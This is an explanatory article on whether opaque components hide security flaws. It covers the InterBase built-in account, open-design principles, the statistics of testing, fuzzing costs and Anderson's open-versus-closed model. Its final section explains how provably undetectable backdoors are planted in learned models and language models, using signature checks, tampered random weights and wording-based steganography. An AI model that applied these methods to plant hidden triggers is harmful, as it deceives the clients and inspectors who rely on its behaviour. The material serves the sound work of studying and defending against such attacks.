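# Black-box systems and security: whether opaque components hide vulnerabilities

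## What a black box is, and why it might be less secure

In computer security, a black box is a component that people examine only through its inputs and outputs. A component is any part of a larger system that has its own job, such as a login routine, a cipher, a database, or a language model that sorts incoming mail. Testers who can also read the component's inner parts have white-box access. In an ordinary program, those parts are the source code that programmers write. In a learned model, they are the weights, which are numbers produced by training, and the activations, which are the values the model computes between input and output. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system break its security rules, and a flaw is latent until the system's defenders find it. Security engineers have long argued that a component nobody can properly test, diagram or understand will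 hold more latent flaws than one that people can read.

A login routine makes a small example. From outside, it takes a name and a password and returns "accept" or "reject". A tester can try correct pairs, wrong passwords, empty fields and very long names, and if every result is right the routine looks sound. With white-box access the same tester might read this:

```
function login(name, password):
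    if name == "politically" and password == "correct":
        return ACCEPT
    if scramble(password) == stored_password[name]:
        return ACCEPT
    return REJECT
```

The first test lets in anyone who knows one fixed username and password, even if they are not on the list of real users. The code is a simplified sketch, but the username and password are real. They opened every copy of InterBase, a database server from Borland, that shipped from 1994 onwards. Shankland (2001) reported for CNET News that the account began as an innocent addition that let one part of the database communicate with another, password-protected part. Borland published the source code in July 2000, and on 18 December a programmer from Firebird, an open-source version of the database, found the account. CERT/CC's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001), an advisory from a computer-emergency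 centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that owners could not delete the account or change its password by normal means. The centre had no reports of anyone exploiting it.

Testing from outside was unlikely to find these credentials. Even a tester who knew to combine an eleven-letter name with a seven-letter password, all in lower case, would face 26¹⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10²⁵. Pairs of dictionary words would have made a much shorter list, but nothing in the server's ordinary behaviour suggested trying them. The closed version was never a perfect black box, though, because according to CERT/CC the password also appeared in plain text in the compiled program. An attacker who took the program apart could have read it at any time.

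### Three sources of opacity

A component can be opaque because its maker withholds the design, because the design is too complicated or poorly documented to follow, or because the component came from training and never had a human-readable design.

A secret cipher is the standard example of a withheld design, and InterBase before July 2000 is another. The maker can read everything and outsiders cannot. The maker can fix this without any research, by deciding to disclose the design to the public or to chosen reviewers under contract. In *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three other US government bodies describe a mundane version of the problem, in which vendors often specify parts of a product vaguely or not at all, and evaluators then skip critical items.

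Old code whose authors have left is the familiar example of a tangle, but CISA and its co-authors think the problem is general. They say manufacturers build software much faster than they can understand it, after decades in which investment in production outpaced investment in understanding. One of their examples is from 2007, when twelve F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan. As they crossed the International Date Line, an unexpected software condition crashed an on-board computer, and navigation, fuel and communication systems failed. No attacker was involved, but the flaw had stayed hidden until the flight triggered it.

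Publishing tangled code helps only if new readers can understand what earlier readers could not. The remedy is to simplify the code, document it, go through the design step by step to list possible attacks (threat modelling), and prove properties of the code mathematically (formal methods). NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026), which applies the agencies' findings to spacecraft and ground systems, treats formal methods as essential. So far, there are only opinions about how much such work could achieve. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) reports that the vast majority of experts at a workshop thought a 10- to 100-fold or greater improvement was possible, and blamed the slow progress on largely non-technical obstacles.

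A language model's behaviour comes from weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data, not from tangled code that someone could tidy up. An engineer who has the complete file can read every number in it without learning what any of them is for. Gary McGraw, a software-security specialist who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Rik Farrow in a 2024 interview that people know the theory and the code, but not how the networks do what they do. McGraw wants a "science of representation", an account of how a network's activity stands for things. That is close to the aim of interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. Asked whether labelling the training data would help, McGraw replied that it would give people some idea of what the model had become without explaining how it works.

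Many commercial models are both withheld by their owners and learned from data, and complaints about them tend not to distinguish the two. McGraw told Duo, a security company's news site, that the owners of these models decide how to manage the risks and then just say "Here's the box". That complaint was about withholding. A regulator could address it by requiring disclosure, but the weights would be no easier to understand afterwards. McGraw made that second point in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, saying that the risks exist in open and closed models alike and that customers who train a model further on their own material only hide them deeper.

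### Where the argument comes from

The argument began with ciphers. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) set six requirements for a military cipher. The second, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no harm if the enemy obtains it. The system here means the tables, code books and machines. The key stays secret, and the correspondents can change it at will.

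Kerckhoffs based this requirement on the risk of capture, with little concern for hidden flaws. An apparatus that many officers carry is at risk in every engagement, so an army that relies on its secrecy has to limit it to a few commanders. Elsewhere in the article, he comes closer to the modern argument. French professors were recommending ciphers that a moderately experienced code-breaker could solve in under an hour, and Kerckhoffs blamed their overconfidence partly on the lack of serious published work on code-breaking. He also describes an enciphered dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who held the key was away. A staff officer solved it without the key in a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*,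 read the article as an early case for publishing attacks so that defenders can learn from them. As Petitcolas points out, however, the principle requires designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, but does not require them to publish it.

Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as one of eight design principles. Under their "open design" principle, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords and never on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check it before relying on it. They added that secrecy is unrealistic for any system with wide distribution. Another of their principles, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design as small and simple as possible, because inspectors have to check protection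 code line by line and can do so only if there is little of it.

Open design is thus a remedy for secrecy, and economy of mechanism is a remedy for complexity. Smith (2012) reviewed the 1975 list and found open design thriving, citing the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that the US government chose through a public process and now uses for classified information. Economy of mechanism, however, had been "left far behind", since both vendors and free-software projects depend on adding features.

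In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) applied the principles to learned models, and they credit Nicolas Papernot with an earlier attempt. They divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and listed 78 risks. Several concern opacity. Engineers deploy a model without knowing why it behaves as it does, other parts of the system come to rely on it, and nobody notices when someone tampers with its output because nobody knew what to expect. McGraw and colleagues conclude from this that opaque systems are much easier to attack than transparent ones, but they based that conclusion on analysis of a design and did not compare attacks on the two. They also accept that some secrecy is sound practice as long as it is not the only protection. McGraw later presented a follow-up analysis for language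 models that lists 81 risks, 23 of them inside the black box that the model's builder controls.

Yet McGraw has also objected to the label. "They're not a black box. They're software," he said of machine-learning algorithms in a 2019 interview with The Parallax, *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*. The objection has force because engineers can divide a learning system into data collection, preprocessing, training, evaluation and production, and ask how someone might attack each part. Schneier, in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), goes further and expects most attacks to go through the conventional software around the model. But McGraw conceded in the same interview that people do not always know why or how these machines do what they do. Engineers who treat a model as software can examine the code that trains and runs it, but the weights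 remain as hard to interpret as before.

### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Every sizeable component contains flaws. (Empirical.)
2. People find flaws by testing a component, by examining its design, or by understanding how it works. (Mostly a matter of definition.)
3. Opacity weakens all three. (Partly definition; how much it weakens each is empirical.)
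4. An attacker needs only one flaw and can go on searching after release. (Empirical, and dependent on the system around the component.)

The conclusion is that opaque components carry more latent flaws than open ones, and are less secure for it.

Premise 1 has solid support for large systems. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all succeeded. More recently, CISA and its co-authors quote a government finding that the US Defense Department probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in its weapon systems, because its testing was limited. Small components may be an exception, since a machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of error in them. Premise 2 holds only if "testing" includes accidents in service, such as the F-22 flight.

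Most disagreement is about premise 3. A maker who withholds a design can still examine it, but outside reviewers cannot. The maker of a learned model is in much the same position as those reviewers. Testing from outside is still possible in every case, but Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason to expect it to miss security flaws in particular. Normal use does not include attempts at improper access, so a mistake that permits such access causes no visible trouble.

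Access to source code helps defenders only if they use it. McGraw and colleagues remark that security problems in popular open-source projects have gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases decades. Opacity also hinders attackers, which is why Shankland called open source a double-edged sword. Publishing the code let a Firebird programmer find the InterBase account, but a malicious reader could have found it just as easily during those five months. The four premises therefore allow that an opaque component could hold more latent flaws and still be safer in practice, if its opacity hinders attackers more than defenders.

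The classic illustration of premise 4 is Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In its example, a defender with ten million hours of testing a year finds 100,000 bugs and a lone attacker finds one, but there is only a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. This implies about a million bugs in total. If the defender has found a share *p* of the flaws and the attacker independently finds *m*, the chance that the defender already knows all *m* is *p*ᵐ. So if the defender has found 90% of the flaws and the attacker finds ten, there is about a 65% chance that the defender has missed at least one of the ten. The result depends on Anderson's assumption that different testers find different bugs. If everybody finds the easy ones first, the defender does much better.

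That calculation holds for any large system, whether published or secret, so premise 4 explains why latent flaws matter but gives no reason to think that opaque components have more of them. An attacker may also need more than one flaw. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor lists defences that are worth having even though they remove no vulnerabilities. Sandboxes, for example, confine a program so that an attacker has to chain several flaws together or achieve less.

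Theory can show, under stated assumptions, what testing from outside can never establish. Experiments can measure how many flaws people or tools find in the same component with and without seeing inside it. Observing software in use shows how long flaws last in practice, though many other differences may also affect the results. A case report can prove that one secret component hid a serious flaw, but it can't show how common such components are.

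## Theory: how much testing from outside can establish

In October 1969, at a NATO conference in Rome, the American computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that properly studied test cases would be enough to check a program, and that the difficulty was finding the right ones. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Buxton and Randell (1970) recorded the exchange in *Software Engineering Techniques*, their report on the conference.

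Dijkstra's remark is a little too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can prove a function correct if the number of possible inputs is finite and the tester tries them all. A function that takes a single byte has only 256 possible inputs, which are easy to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and most components accept far more. Testers then have to work from a sample, and statistics limits what they can conclude from it.

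### What a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose a component fails on a share *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester picks *n* inputs at random from the same mix. The chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The chance of *n* passes falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, and is lower still for any larger *p*. So a tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

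A thousand tests with no failures support a failure rate below 0.3%. To support a rate below one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion tests with no failures. That takes 95 years at one test a second, but only 50 minutes at a million a second.

Safety engineers face a harder version of the problem, because their requirements apply to hours of operation and a computer may handle many inputs in an hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a control computer that handles ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Ten hours is 360,000 inputs, so the permitted failure rate per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the 3/*n* rule, the tester needs about 10¹⁵ clean tests, which would take 3.4 million years at normal operating speed. Butler and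 Finelli calculated that a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. The wait is practical only for systems that receive inputs slowly. If the computer received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would be about 16 months.

They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

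The other way to seek very high reliability is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. No one can confirm independence at the required level without another impossibly long test.

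Littlewood and Strigini also modeled how confident an observer should be after watching a program run without failure. If the observer has no prior opinion about the program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) under their model. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000, and can be 95% sure of only about 53 more. An observer who has good reasons to trust the program beforehand can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from those earlier reasons. In one of their examples, an observer willing to test for only 1,000 hours must already believe that the program's median life is about a million hours in order to believe it after the test.

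They concluded that better statistics would not help, because there is too little evidence. One practical answer is to design the surrounding system so that its software does not need such extreme reliability. They cite a British guideline for nuclear plants under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is feasible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later international safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

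None of this is peculiar to black boxes. Butler and Finelli looked at statistical models that take a program's internal structure into account, and these led back to the same impossible amounts of testing. White-box access helps with extreme reliability only if it supplies a different kind of evidence, such as a proof. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about that too, since a proof can contain errors and applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the real one. In 1993 they thought that there were no application problems for which proof gave practically complete assurance. (Later projects have given proof a better record, which experiments can measure.)

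### Attackers choose their inputs

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in service. Attackers break that assumption because they look for inputs that ordinary users never send. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An engineer concerned with reliability can reasonably leave such faults alone, but an attacker who learns which input triggers one can exploit it immediately and repeatedly.

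The extreme case is a trigger, a rare input that sets off behaviour the component otherwise never shows. Suppose a component reads a 64-bit message number, and one value out of 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, gives the sender administrator rights. At a million tests a second, trying every value takes about 585,000 years. A tester who spends a year on random values has one chance in 585,000 of hitting the right one. If no test fails, the 3/*n* rule lets the tester state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in ten trillion. That statement would be true, but anyone who knew the number could still use it to gain administrator rights.

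With the source code, the same tester might see this:

```
function handle(message):
    if message.number == 0x9F3A61C7D2045BE8:
        return GRANT_ADMIN
    return process(message)
```

The value is in the second line, and software can find it too. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes "white-box fuzzing", in which a tool works through a program's possible paths and uses an equation solver to find inputs that make the program take each one. Here the solver has a single equation to satisfy, and the answer is the constant.

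More computers would help the outside tester a little. A million machines at the same speed would try every value in seven months, but doubling the trigger's length would put the search out of reach again, while making no difference to someone reading the code.

A careful saboteur can make a backdoor harder to find or understand by reading the code. If the program scrambles the message number with a one-way function and compares the result with a stored value, a reader can see that some number opens the backdoor and delete the line, but can't work out which number it is. The saboteur can also spread the condition across thousands of lines of tangled code, where the reader may miss it. A learned model can contain a planted trigger that doesn't appear in any line of code.

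### Recognising a wrong answer

Testers cannot always tell a failure from a success. A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is right, and some programs have no practical one. Elaine Weyuker, an American computer scientist, called such programs "non-testable" in a 1982 paper. Teaching slides by COINSE, a software-engineering research group, list three types: programs written to find an answer nobody knows, programs with too much output to check, and programs whose testers misunderstand them and approve wrong results.

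If a program is meant to find the shortest delivery route through 1,000 addresses, a tester can check that its route visits every address and add up the length. But the tester cannot confirm that no shorter route exists without solving the same problem some other way.

A partial remedy is to check relations between outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. If the tester doubles every distance on the map, the length of the best route should double. If the tester lists the addresses in a different order, the length should stay the same. A program that breaks either rule has a bug, and the tester can discover this without knowing the right answer for any map. A program can still pass both checks and be wrong, for example if its routes are always exactly 10% too long. The same approach works on a learned model that sorts mail. Nobody can write down the correct label for every possible message,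 but changing "Hi" to "Hello" in a harmless one should not cause the model to label it a threat.

Missing oracles are a particular problem in security. Crashes are easy to recognise, which is why fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of machine-made inputs, is mostly used to find them. Böhme and Cadar mention tools called sanitizers, which add checks that stop a program when they detect errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. These checks catch misuse of memory, for example, but not logins by people who aren't entitled to access. A tester who happened to type InterBase's built-in username and password would have seen an ordinary successful login, and would have recognised the fault only by also knowing that no such user was on the list.

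Checking the answers also takes time. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester has to judge each answer as well as produce it, so a test often takes much longer than the operation it tests. If a person spends a minute on each of three billion outputs, the 50-minute job would take about 5,700 years.

### Coverage and the price of the next bug

Perlis's advice to find the right test cases is easier to follow when the tester can read the code. Code coverage measures how much of a program runs during a set of tests. The simplest version counts the lines that run. Branch coverage also counts the outcomes of each decision, so an "if" needs one test where the condition is true and one where it is false.

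In the simplified InterBase login routine, testing a correct password and a wrong one runs the last two `return` lines but not the first. A coverage report would mark that first `return ACCEPT` as not run, and anyone who checked why would find the built-in account. Even full coverage can miss bugs, however. One test is enough to run the line `average = total / count`, but the tester will see the crash only if `count` is zero in that test.

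Many modern fuzzers use code coverage as a guide. Böhme and Cadar call these "gray-box" tools. When an input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it to get deeper into the program. This small amount of inside information can greatly reduce the number of guesses needed. If a program compares its input with a 64-bit trigger in a single step, coverage doesn't help, because a near miss runs the same code as any other miss. But if the program compares the number one byte at a time, and the fuzzer can detect each successful comparison as new code, it can find each of the eight bytes in at most 256 guesses. That makes at most 2,048 guesses in all, which would take about two milliseconds at a million guesses a second.

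Even with this guidance, finding new bugs takes more and more computing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, ran two popular gray-box fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They measured bugs found and several kinds of coverage, including "edges" (jumps between blocks of code) and "features" (which combine edges with details such as how often each ran). To estimate the effect of adding machines, they rescaled the recorded times, assuming that two machines would finish the same run in half the time. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the results are a best case.

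Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But in a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added only about as many new bugs as the last. Reid (2020), in notes on the work, quotes a comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one after that is harder. On a benchmark of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, the doubling pattern accounted for more than 97% of the variation. The fit was looser for one of the coverage measures, falling to 73% on one program.

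Böhme and Falk illustrate the result with an imaginary case. Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines until they stop finding anything, then switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

That helps a defender with a large budget, as long as the attacker searches in the same way. The result does not apply to an attacker who uses a different tool or has access to code that the defender's fuzzer never reached. Anderson remarks in his later work on open and closed systems that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, then show several bugs soon after a second person takes over.

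### One attacker against a large testing team

The lone attacker in *Why Information Security is Hard* has much better prospects, because every bug in that example is equally hard to find. The calculation below corrects a slip in the published figures. The product has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, so testing uncovers an average of one bug every 1,000 hours. The attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug, while the defender tests for ten million hours a year and finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total.

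The published figures of 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance would require 100 million hours of testing. With the stated ten million hours a year, the defender has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug after one year, so the attacker's position is even stronger than Anderson claimed. At that rate, the defender would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding any particular bug.

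Anderson considers ways the defender's odds might improve. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. The attacker then needs 100 times as many hours, but could recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other groups, and the defender still knows only 1% of the bugs that matter. A single fix might also remove a whole class of bugs, which would help a great deal if the class is large. For example, a new compiler could prevent stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

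The last way around this problem is to keep the security-critical part of the system small. If that part had 1,000 equally rare bugs instead of a million, the attacker would need a million hours to find one, or a thousand years of spare time. Anderson doubted that commercial vendors would do this, because a small protected core makes applications harder to write. The calculation still gives a numerical reason for Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism, whether or not the code is secret.

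### When opening a system helps both sides equally

*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) compares a system whose testers have the source code with one whose testers do not, to find out what secrecy itself changes. The model starts from the observation that some bugs show up every few minutes and others once in a million hours, and that testers tend to find the common ones first.

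Suppose that there are roughly as many bugs at each scale of rarity: as many that appear about once in 1,000 hours as once in 10,000 or 100,000. In symbols, the number of bugs with a failure rate near ε is proportional to *K*/ε, where *K* is larger for worse code. A bug of rate ε survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−ε*t*). Adding up the failure rates of the survivors gives

```
failure rate after t hours = ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t
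```

To make failures ten times rarer, the testers have to work about ten times as long in total. The number of bugs found is the sum of *K*/*t* over time, which grows with the logarithm of *t*. So each doubling of effort yields the same number of new bugs, as Böhme and Falk later observed with fuzzers.

Suppose every bug takes λ times as long to find without the source code. Anderson's later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. Defenders who test from outside for *t* hours do the equivalent of *t*/λ hours of testing with the source, so someone who had the source would find the remaining bugs at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. Attackers who also lack the source work λ times more slowly, so the λs cancel and they find bugs at a rate of *K*/*t*. This is the same rate as for the open system, so the closed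 system resists attackers equally well even though it contains more latent flaws.

The table extends the model to all four combinations of access. The last column assumes 10,000 hours of testing, *K* = 1 and λ = 5.

| Defenders have the source | Attackers have the source | Rate at which attackers find flaws | Average search per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | *K*/*t* | 10,000 hours |
| No | No | *K*/*t* | 10,000 hours |
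| Yes | No | *K*/(λ*t*) | 50,000 hours |
| No | Yes | λ*K*/*t* | 2,000 hours |

A vendor that tests with its own source code and keeps it secret gets the 50,000-hour result. Anderson argues that this advantage of secrecy soon shrinks, because outside trial users put in far more hours than the vendor's staff. If 50 employees each spend 1,000 hours with the code and 20,000 outsiders then try the product without it, the outsiders match the staff's effective testing after 250 hours each, even if λ is 100. The argument is convincing for ordinary bugs but weaker for security flaws, which normal use seldom exposes.

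The 2,000-hour case is the dangerous one, where defenders have tested only from outside and an attacker then steals the code or reverse-engineers the compiled program. All the flaws that were too hard for the defenders to find become λ times easier for the attacker to find. A customer who can test a sealed product only from outside is in this position if an attacker gains more access to its internals. InterBase's owners were in a similar position before July 2000, because the password was readable in the compiled program.

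Anderson's equality result depends on several assumptions. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent and follow the same distribution, testers must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one immediately. Anderson found some support for independence in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2004), which reported that the stock of vulnerabilities in two older operating systems ran down only slowly. The assumption about prompt fixes is much less realistic. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's own group once gave a vendor nine months to repair a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

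When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source code to see whether it applies, while an attacker on Windows has to build test cases. This gives both attackers and defenders of Linux a head start, and which side benefits depends on who moves first and how quickly users install the fix.

Code quality and the quality of testing matter too. Programmers may take more care when they expect strangers to read their work, which would lower *K*. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If testing grew in proportion to users, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He guessed that better code and more effective bug reports had made up the difference for Linux. The counts don't establish this, since they depend on how hard people look as well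 as on how many flaws there are.

Flaws that resemble each other are the most awkward case for a closed system, because finding one can make the others easier to find. The model leaves out this effect. Banks had used special cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The banks had little warning, because the processors had shown few problems until then.

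Anderson called for data on which of these departures matter most. He suggested following a program that had split into an open and a closed version, and measuring how each version's reliability grew.

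## Theory: hidden triggers in learned models

A tester with a program's source code can find a 64-bit trigger by reading one line. A learned model has no such line, but anyone who holds the weights can run any analysis on them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models this is not enough to find a planted trigger, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

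In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank checks its accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company has built in a hidden trigger that gets any application approved if a few small details are changed, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. Applications altered this way are so rare in ordinary data that the bank's check never includes one.

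### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor in this sense consists of two procedures. The first is a dishonest training procedure that produces a tampered model and a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input very slightly so that the model gives a different output. Practically every input therefore has its own triggered version, which only the holder of the key can produce.

To define undetectability, imagine an inspector who receives one model and has to say whether it came from honest or dishonest training. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is a security setting that works like the length of a key. "Noticeably better" refers to this gap:

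```
| P(test reports "tampered", given a tampered model)
  − P(test reports "tampered", given a clean model) |
```

As *n* grows, the gap has to shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and 1 over any other fixed power of *n*. A test that tries every possible key would eventually work, but it isn't efficient because each extra bit doubles the time. The definition covers tests nobody has invented yet, which makes it much stronger than a report that a backdoor got past today's scanners.

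A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it meets this standard against inspectors with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it also meets it against inspectors with white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) states that white-box access here includes the training data as well as every weight. An inspector who has the weights can also run any query, so white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee.

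### A signature check that queries cannot find

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the private key can produce a valid one. The attacker adds such a check to an existing model, roughly like this:

```
function tampered_model(input):
    message, wanted_answer, signature = split(input)
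    if verify(PUBLIC_KEY, message + wanted_answer, signature):
        return wanted_answer
    return original_model(input)
```

An ordinary input doesn't contain a valid signature, so it fails the check and the model answers as it did before. To use the backdoor, the attacker writes a valid signature into the part of the input that the check reads. An outsider would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. This works for any model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing other people use the backdoor doesn't help, because old signatures don't reveal how to sign a new input.

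Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the checking machinery. As with a scrambled trigger in ordinary code, an inspector who has the weights might therefore recognise the machinery and remove it, but can't work out an input that activates the backdoor. Further training may not remove the backdoor. The researchers showed how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. The converted network is similar in size, with one extra layer.

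### Structure hidden in the random numbers

The white-box construction covers a much narrower class of models, which use a method called random Fourier features. These models have a single hidden layer. Each unit in it multiplies the input by a list of random numbers, adds up the results and takes a cosine. Training never changes those random numbers. It sets only the final weights *w*, which combine the units:

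```
answer = sign of  Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))
```

Here *x* is the input, each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers and each *bᵢ* is a random shift. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and cheats only when drawing the numbers in each *gᵢ*. These numbers look like draws from a bell curve, but they contain a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. This pattern means that adding a secret vector to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, so a unit that gave 0.81 now gives about −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the answer flips.

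An inspector could catch this only by noticing the pattern in a space with many dimensions, without knowing its direction. Cryptographers call this problem Continuous Learning With Errors. It is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems.

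Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. To detect it, an inspector would have to solve a problem called sparse PCA, which here means detecting a little extra variation along a direction that involves only a few coordinates. The case for its hardness rests on another problem, planted clique, where the task is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

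An inspector who knows the training method, the data and every weight of these models still has no efficient way to tell a clean model from a tampered one, because the inspector doesn't know how the trainer chose the random numbers. The researchers therefore suggest that clients either supply those numbers themselves or have several servers generate them jointly, and that they also demand a cryptographic proof that the training ran as agreed. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The approach also doesn't help a client who hires a company for its expertise and so can't specify the training in advance.

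The Fourier backdoor is a weak attack. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even better than the planted ones. The key therefore gives its owner little advantage, although the proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds.

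### Deeper networks and language models

Later work has extended the white-box result to some modern networks, which have many layers, but each time with conditions. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) consider companies that scramble every model before release to protect trade secrets and training data. They assume a very strong kind of scrambling, indistinguishability obfuscation, under which no efficient test can tell apart two programs of similar size with identical behaviour. A company that scrambles its models this way can hide a signature-style backdoor in any neural network, even from a buyer who has all the weights.

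Language models needed an extra step, because an attacker can't make tiny numerical changes to text. Kalavasis and colleagues instead hide the signal in the choice of wording, assuming a suitable method of steganography (concealing messages in ordinary-looking text) exists. They call their constructions purely theoretical. Known forms of this obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, and a buyer could refuse obfuscated models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions another design, which builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. Nobody with realistic computing power can trigger that backdoor without the key, but the design doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability.

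Bogdanov and colleagues create a hidden trigger without obfuscation. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random layer that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer plants a secret vector in the first layer, and adding it to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, an altered image of an ankle boot was much closer to the original, in the network's internal representation, than a different picture of a boot was. An attacker could use this to make a model treat two very different inputs as the same.

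The guarantee holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, that bound is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible.

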